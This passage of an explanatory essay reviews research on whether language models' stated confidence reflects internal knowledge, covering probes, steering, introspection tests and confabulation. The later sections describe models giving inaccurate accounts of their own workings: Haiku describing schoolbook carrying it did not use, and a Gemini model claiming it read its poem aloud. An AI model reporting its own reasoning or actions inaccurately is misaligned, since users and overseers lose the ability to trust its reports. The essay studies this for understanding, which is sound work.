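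Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their confidence from the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, while chatbots may be "merely parroting" the confidence judgments in their training data. Their evidence for parroting is mixed. A model that copied people's confidence should be most confident on the same questions as people. The chatbots broadly fit this pattern on the sketches and the second trivia set, but in the first trivia study only Claude Sonnet's confidence clearly followed people's.

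An older model, GPT-4, fits the description better. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people 60 questions about Japan and gave GPT-4 the same set 87 times. People's accuracy fell from 73% on two-option questions to 52% on open-ended ones, and their confidence fell from 72% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 95% to 93%. Its confidence barely changed with the format, as we would expect if it had a fixed habit of sounding sure.

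### What changes the figure

If a model's stated confidence reflects what it knows, it shouldn't change much when the question and answer stay the same. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that in five small Qwen2.5 models, slightly different wordings of the request for confidence produced scores that barely correlated with each other. The scores had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than output consistency, but only because they clustered near the models' average accuracy. Output consistency was about twice as good at separating easy questions from hard ones.

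The figure also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave their six chat models a question and put a proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Models were more confident in the answers presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". (The paper's headline figure is "up to 26%".) The effect varied a lot between models. With phrases, it was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 3 for the largest Llama model.

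In this test, the researchers assigned the answers, using all four options for each question, so three quarters were wrong. The extra confidence made calibration worse, although it might be reasonable for a model to be more confident in an answer it had chosen itself. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, which suggests that part of it comes from the assistant role rather than the model's knowledge of the subject.

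Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict, from its hidden states, how often it was right. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only how sure it was. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe 85%.

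Each probe reads a single direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. For the probes' directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its likely accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and two probes can measure related quantities along different directions. Another method, based on the difference between average hidden states in high and low cases, gave a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and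 Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated figures, steering the model towards the probe's estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, which is better evidence that the models' usual figures left out useful information.

### Correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The earlier abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues had linked stated confidence to declining to answer, but had not tested whether it followed this readiness more closely than it followed correctness.

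In the first phase of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence with one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in the prompt mentioned a second phase. In that phase the model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or abstain. If it committed, the answer would go to a fictitious user, and if it abstained, the reply would be "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model committed to from answers it withheld. The gap between the two is

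$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four models that answer without written reasoning took two multiple-choice tests, giving eight combinations of model and test. Token probabilities predicted correctness and commitment about equally well, with a median gap of 0.02 between the two. The median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in phrases, which also predicted correctness less well, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The result held for four models that reason in writing, on tests that included very hard questions with free-form answers. Across all 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence scale, the average gap for stated confidence was 0.16.

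This kind of gap could arise even if stated confidence really were an estimate of correctness. If someone takes an umbrella whenever they think rain is more likely than not, their estimate of the chance of rain predicts perfectly whether they take the umbrella, but only roughly whether it rains. To rule this explanation out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

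That doesn't quite follow, because a model may misjudge an answer in the same way when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to commit. The remainder would then predict commitment but not correctness. The result is good evidence that the remainder holds little extra information about whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the remainder reflects readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence follows commitment more closely.

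Hidden states gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of committing or abstaining. A probe predicting which the model would later do reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one predicting whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the scores were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared after the model answered. Steering the model towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of the steering pattern shared with token probabilities. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway.

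These results change how to read the earlier experiments on Gemma 3, which found that the model stores a signal just after its answer, in what seemed to be an evaluation of whether the answer was right, and uses it when asked for its confidence. In both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden states at that point contain much more information about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence therefore depends on the model's internal state, contrary to the simplest version of the learned-talk view, but a stated confidence of 90% may mainly reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

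## Whether accurate confidence rules out confabulation

A model could give accurate confidence figures without inspecting its own state, because hard questions often look hard. Anyone can guess from the wording that nearly every model can name the capital of France and that few can give the birth year of a minor medieval bishop. On this view, the model infers its confidence from such cues. Its figures may be right most of the time, but it may still be making up the answers they describe.

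Psychologists have had much the same dispute about people. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, asked how people predict what they will remember. In a typical experiment, participants study pairs of words and estimate, after each pair, their chance of recalling the second word when they see the first. One theory is that they judge this directly from the strength of the memory. Koriat argued that they infer it, often without realising, from cues such as how closely the two words are related, how easily an item comes to mind and how familiar the prompt feels. If so, the accuracy of their predictions depends on how well those cues predict recall.

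The cues can mislead. In an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan that Koriat describes, people studied related pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better. One person's predictions are also moderately accurate about what somebody else will recall, possibly because people find the same items hard.

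Inference can also use private information. For example, only the person trying to remember a word can sense how easily it comes to mind. In Koriat's experiments, practice made people more underconfident but better at telling which items they would recall. Koriat attributed this to people relying less on how the items looked and more on internal cues of this kind. We therefore need to find out both whether a model's confidence uses information that an outsider lacks and whether the model treats that information as being about itself.

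### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design to test whether P(IK), a model's trained prediction of its own success, measures more than a question's general difficulty. Model A had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each then learned to predict its own success on trivia questions. The two models mostly succeeded on the same questions, so the useful cases were the 650 test questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

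| Test questions | Model A's mean P(IK) | Model B's mean P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer, though the differences were small: 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have ranked the two sets of questions the same way.

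Some of this may come from the training data for P(IK), since any network trained on A's record can learn which topics A is good at. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained both networks on both records. The two networks tied at predicting A's success, with an AUROC of 0.863, but B's network did better than A's at predicting B's success (0.872 against 0.846). If B's network were simply the better predictor, it should have done better on A's record too. These results allow at most a small advantage for a network predicting its own success.

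In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in newer models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. On the full datasets, using a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. This limits what we can conclude from the earlier probes that predicted success before a model had answered. Those probes showed that a model's hidden states contained information about whether it would succeed, but another model's hidden states might have predicted this almost as well.

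The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so signs that predict one model's success usually predict the other's too. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the probes on a model's own hidden states did about 5% better on factual questions, and they did better for every model and factual dataset. They still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a particular fact from memory.

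This test puts the probe on the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage. That probe was trained on the full dataset, where signs that the other model would succeed usually meant that both would. On questions where the models disagree, the same signs are signs that the model being predicted will fail. The 5% gap is good evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to one model, but it exaggerates how useful that information is on ordinary questions.

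Even when researchers can extract information from a model with a probe, the model may not be able to report it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested reports directly in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, measured how much more probability a model gave to one than to the other, and separately asked it about the grammar. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. However, they studied grammar and word prediction, not confidence. Kumaran and colleagues provide more direct evidence on confidence, because their experiments traced a stored signal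 into the confidence figure Gemma stated, but they compared that figure with Gemma's token probabilities and not with an outsider's prediction.

### Is it information about itself?

A model could learn to express doubt by imitating human writing, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) judged models by their choices. The method comes from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult test. Each model first answered a set of questions on its own. After seeing how a teammate had done on other questions, it played a game in which it could answer each question or delegate it to the teammate. The aim was for the team to get as many right answers as possible, so a model that could tell which questions it would get wrong should have delegated those.

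Ackerman measured the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right before, controlling for visible cues such as the question's topic and length. Across models released from early 2024 to August 2025, the highest correlation was 0.3. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers. This predicted delegation better, with the highest correlation for any model nearly 0.5.

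Cues about a question's difficulty were often at least as influential, and models misused them. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman reports that models could also succeed when they had to choose only between "answer" and "delegate". This counts against the simplest version of a possible objection, that models choose "delegate" by default when no answer has much probability, without needing to register that they are unsure.

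Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give a more general version in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where they set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone (privileged access), and the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I was guessing" (second-order computation). They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states exceed some size. Its reports could be reliable and depend on the internal state, but the rule wouldn't represent that state as its own. Similarly, widely spread probabilities could make the words "I'm not sure" more likely without the model representing its uncertainty.

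Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told Claude models that patterns for particular concepts might be added to their hidden states, then added some and asked whether the models noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues included trials in which they left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had done well on the original test often reported tampering with their hidden states in these trials. Even when "text manipulation" was one of the options, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Their reports may therefore have indicated only that something was unusual.

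Singh and colleagues didn't test confidence, but they suggest what would count as better evidence of second-order computation, including signs that a model uses a signal as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge. The signal in Gemma is partial evidence of this, since it is linked to both the model's stated confidence and its decisions to abstain. But Kumaran later found that stated confidence follows commitment more closely than correctness, which makes it less clear what the signal represents.

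One reply is that this requirement is too strict, because inferred self-knowledge is still self-knowledge. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition that allows for such inference, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In the paper's example, a Gemini model correctly inferred from its consistent, unsurprising replies that its temperature setting, which controls the randomness of its output, was low.

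Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone who reads their temperature off a thermometer isn't introspecting. They argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its own state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They also found that models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting was, and that models' reports were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

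The stricter definition makes sense if the point of asking a model is to learn something that an outside test can't provide, but confabulation needs a different standard. If a model has learned that it usually gets questions about obscure bishops wrong, and gives its answer to one of them a 20% chance of being right, it has good grounds for that figure. The figure isn't a confabulation, even though an outsider might have given the same one.

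### Noticing the gap

In the clinical sense, a confabulation is an ill-grounded claim whose speaker doesn't notice that it is ill-grounded. If a model invents the bishop's birth year but gives it a 20% chance of being right, the claim is ill-grounded, but the model's estimate of its own reliability is well-grounded. Bortolotti's patient Henry gave no such warning when he filled the gaps in his memory. Low confidence in a fabrication therefore counts against confabulation in this sense, at least if "noticing" means that the model registers the problem and its reply reflects it. These experiments can't settle whether the model also has something like a feeling of doubt.

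Good calibration over many answers is weaker evidence against confabulation, because a perfectly calibrated model may still give the same confidence to answers it made up and to the facts it knows best. The more relevant measure is discrimination, specifically whether the model gives low confidence to the answers it made up. Gemma did poorly at this, accepting most of its wrong trivia answers when asked to check them.

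Part of the mechanism is visible in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke down the model's computation into features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about him. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

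The chat format turned on "can't answer" features, and Batkin's unfamiliar name strengthened them. For Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. They had to intervene strongly to get such effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so this account covers only part of the mechanism.

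This signal of ignorance is real and affects the model's answers, but it responds to familiarity, which doesn't guarantee that the model has the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that it can misfire when a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features and the model makes up a fact about the person. People can make a similar mistake. According to Koriat, seeing the answers to general-knowledge questions in advance makes them come to mind faster later, which may be why people then feel surer of them. A signal like Haiku's can be right about most questions and still fail to prevent confabulations about well-known people.

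### Arbitrary errors and stable ones

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as outputs that are both wrong and arbitrary. A confidence signal that tracks output consistency, as Yax and colleagues' trained predictors did on unfamiliar subjects, is well suited to catching these, but it will miss errors that the model makes every time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It consistently gets 70 right and 10 wrong. On the other 20, its answer varies between a right one and a wrong one, and it gets 10 right. If its confidence equals its consistency, it gives 100% to the 80 stable answers, of which 87.5% are right, and 50% to the other 20, of which half are right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, which is respectable. Low confidence marks all 10 arbitrary errors but none of the 10 stable ones. Lowering the confidence in stable answers from 100% to 87.5% would make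 the calibration perfect, but the stable errors would still get the same confidence as the 70 stable correct answers.

Signals other than consistency might catch the stable errors, but Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues that suggests this will be difficult. When a model erred by recalling incorrect knowledge, its internal states looked the same as when it was right.

How much this matters depends on the definition of confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors a model makes consistently, so a model could report low confidence in every confabulation by their definition and still be confidently wrong on a tenth of the questions. Reporting low confidence also lets a user discount arbitrary answers but doesn't stop the model from producing them.

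### Explaining the cause

Accurate confidence has least to do with confabulation in Nisbett and Wilson's sense, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. Inference from cues can fully justify saying "This answer is 80% likely to be right", because that statement isn't about how the speaker arrived at the answer. But "I chose this because of that" is a claim about a cause, and a plausible guess about a cause can be false, as it was for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

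A model could be perfectly calibrated on every sum and still explain wrongly how it found each answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses features that work like a lookup table, including one that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Asked how it found the sum, Haiku describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Its answer is right, and high confidence in it would be justified, but its circuits don't follow the procedure it describes.

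Comșa and Shanahan give a plainer case, in which a Gemini model wrote a short poem about elephants. When asked about its creative process, the model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They think the whole account was most likely a fabrication modelled on what human writers say. Ackerman noticed something similar in the delegation game. When the format allowed it, Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered reasons for delegating or answering, and these often contradicted each other.

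A single report can also mix true and invented claims. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly noticed that Lindsey had added an "all caps" pattern to its hidden states, it described the pattern as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected and identified the pattern, but says the rest may be embellishment.

Models can sometimes report the causes of their choices correctly. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or refrigerators. Each person gave a random weight to each of five features, and the training examples showed only the choices, never the weights. When asked afterwards how much each feature had counted, the models gave weights that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that had driven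 their choices. Versions without the training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense about what people like doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice not included in that training. The models may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it, but they were reporting real causes. The researchers could establish this only by comparing the reports with the choices, which calibration tests don't do.
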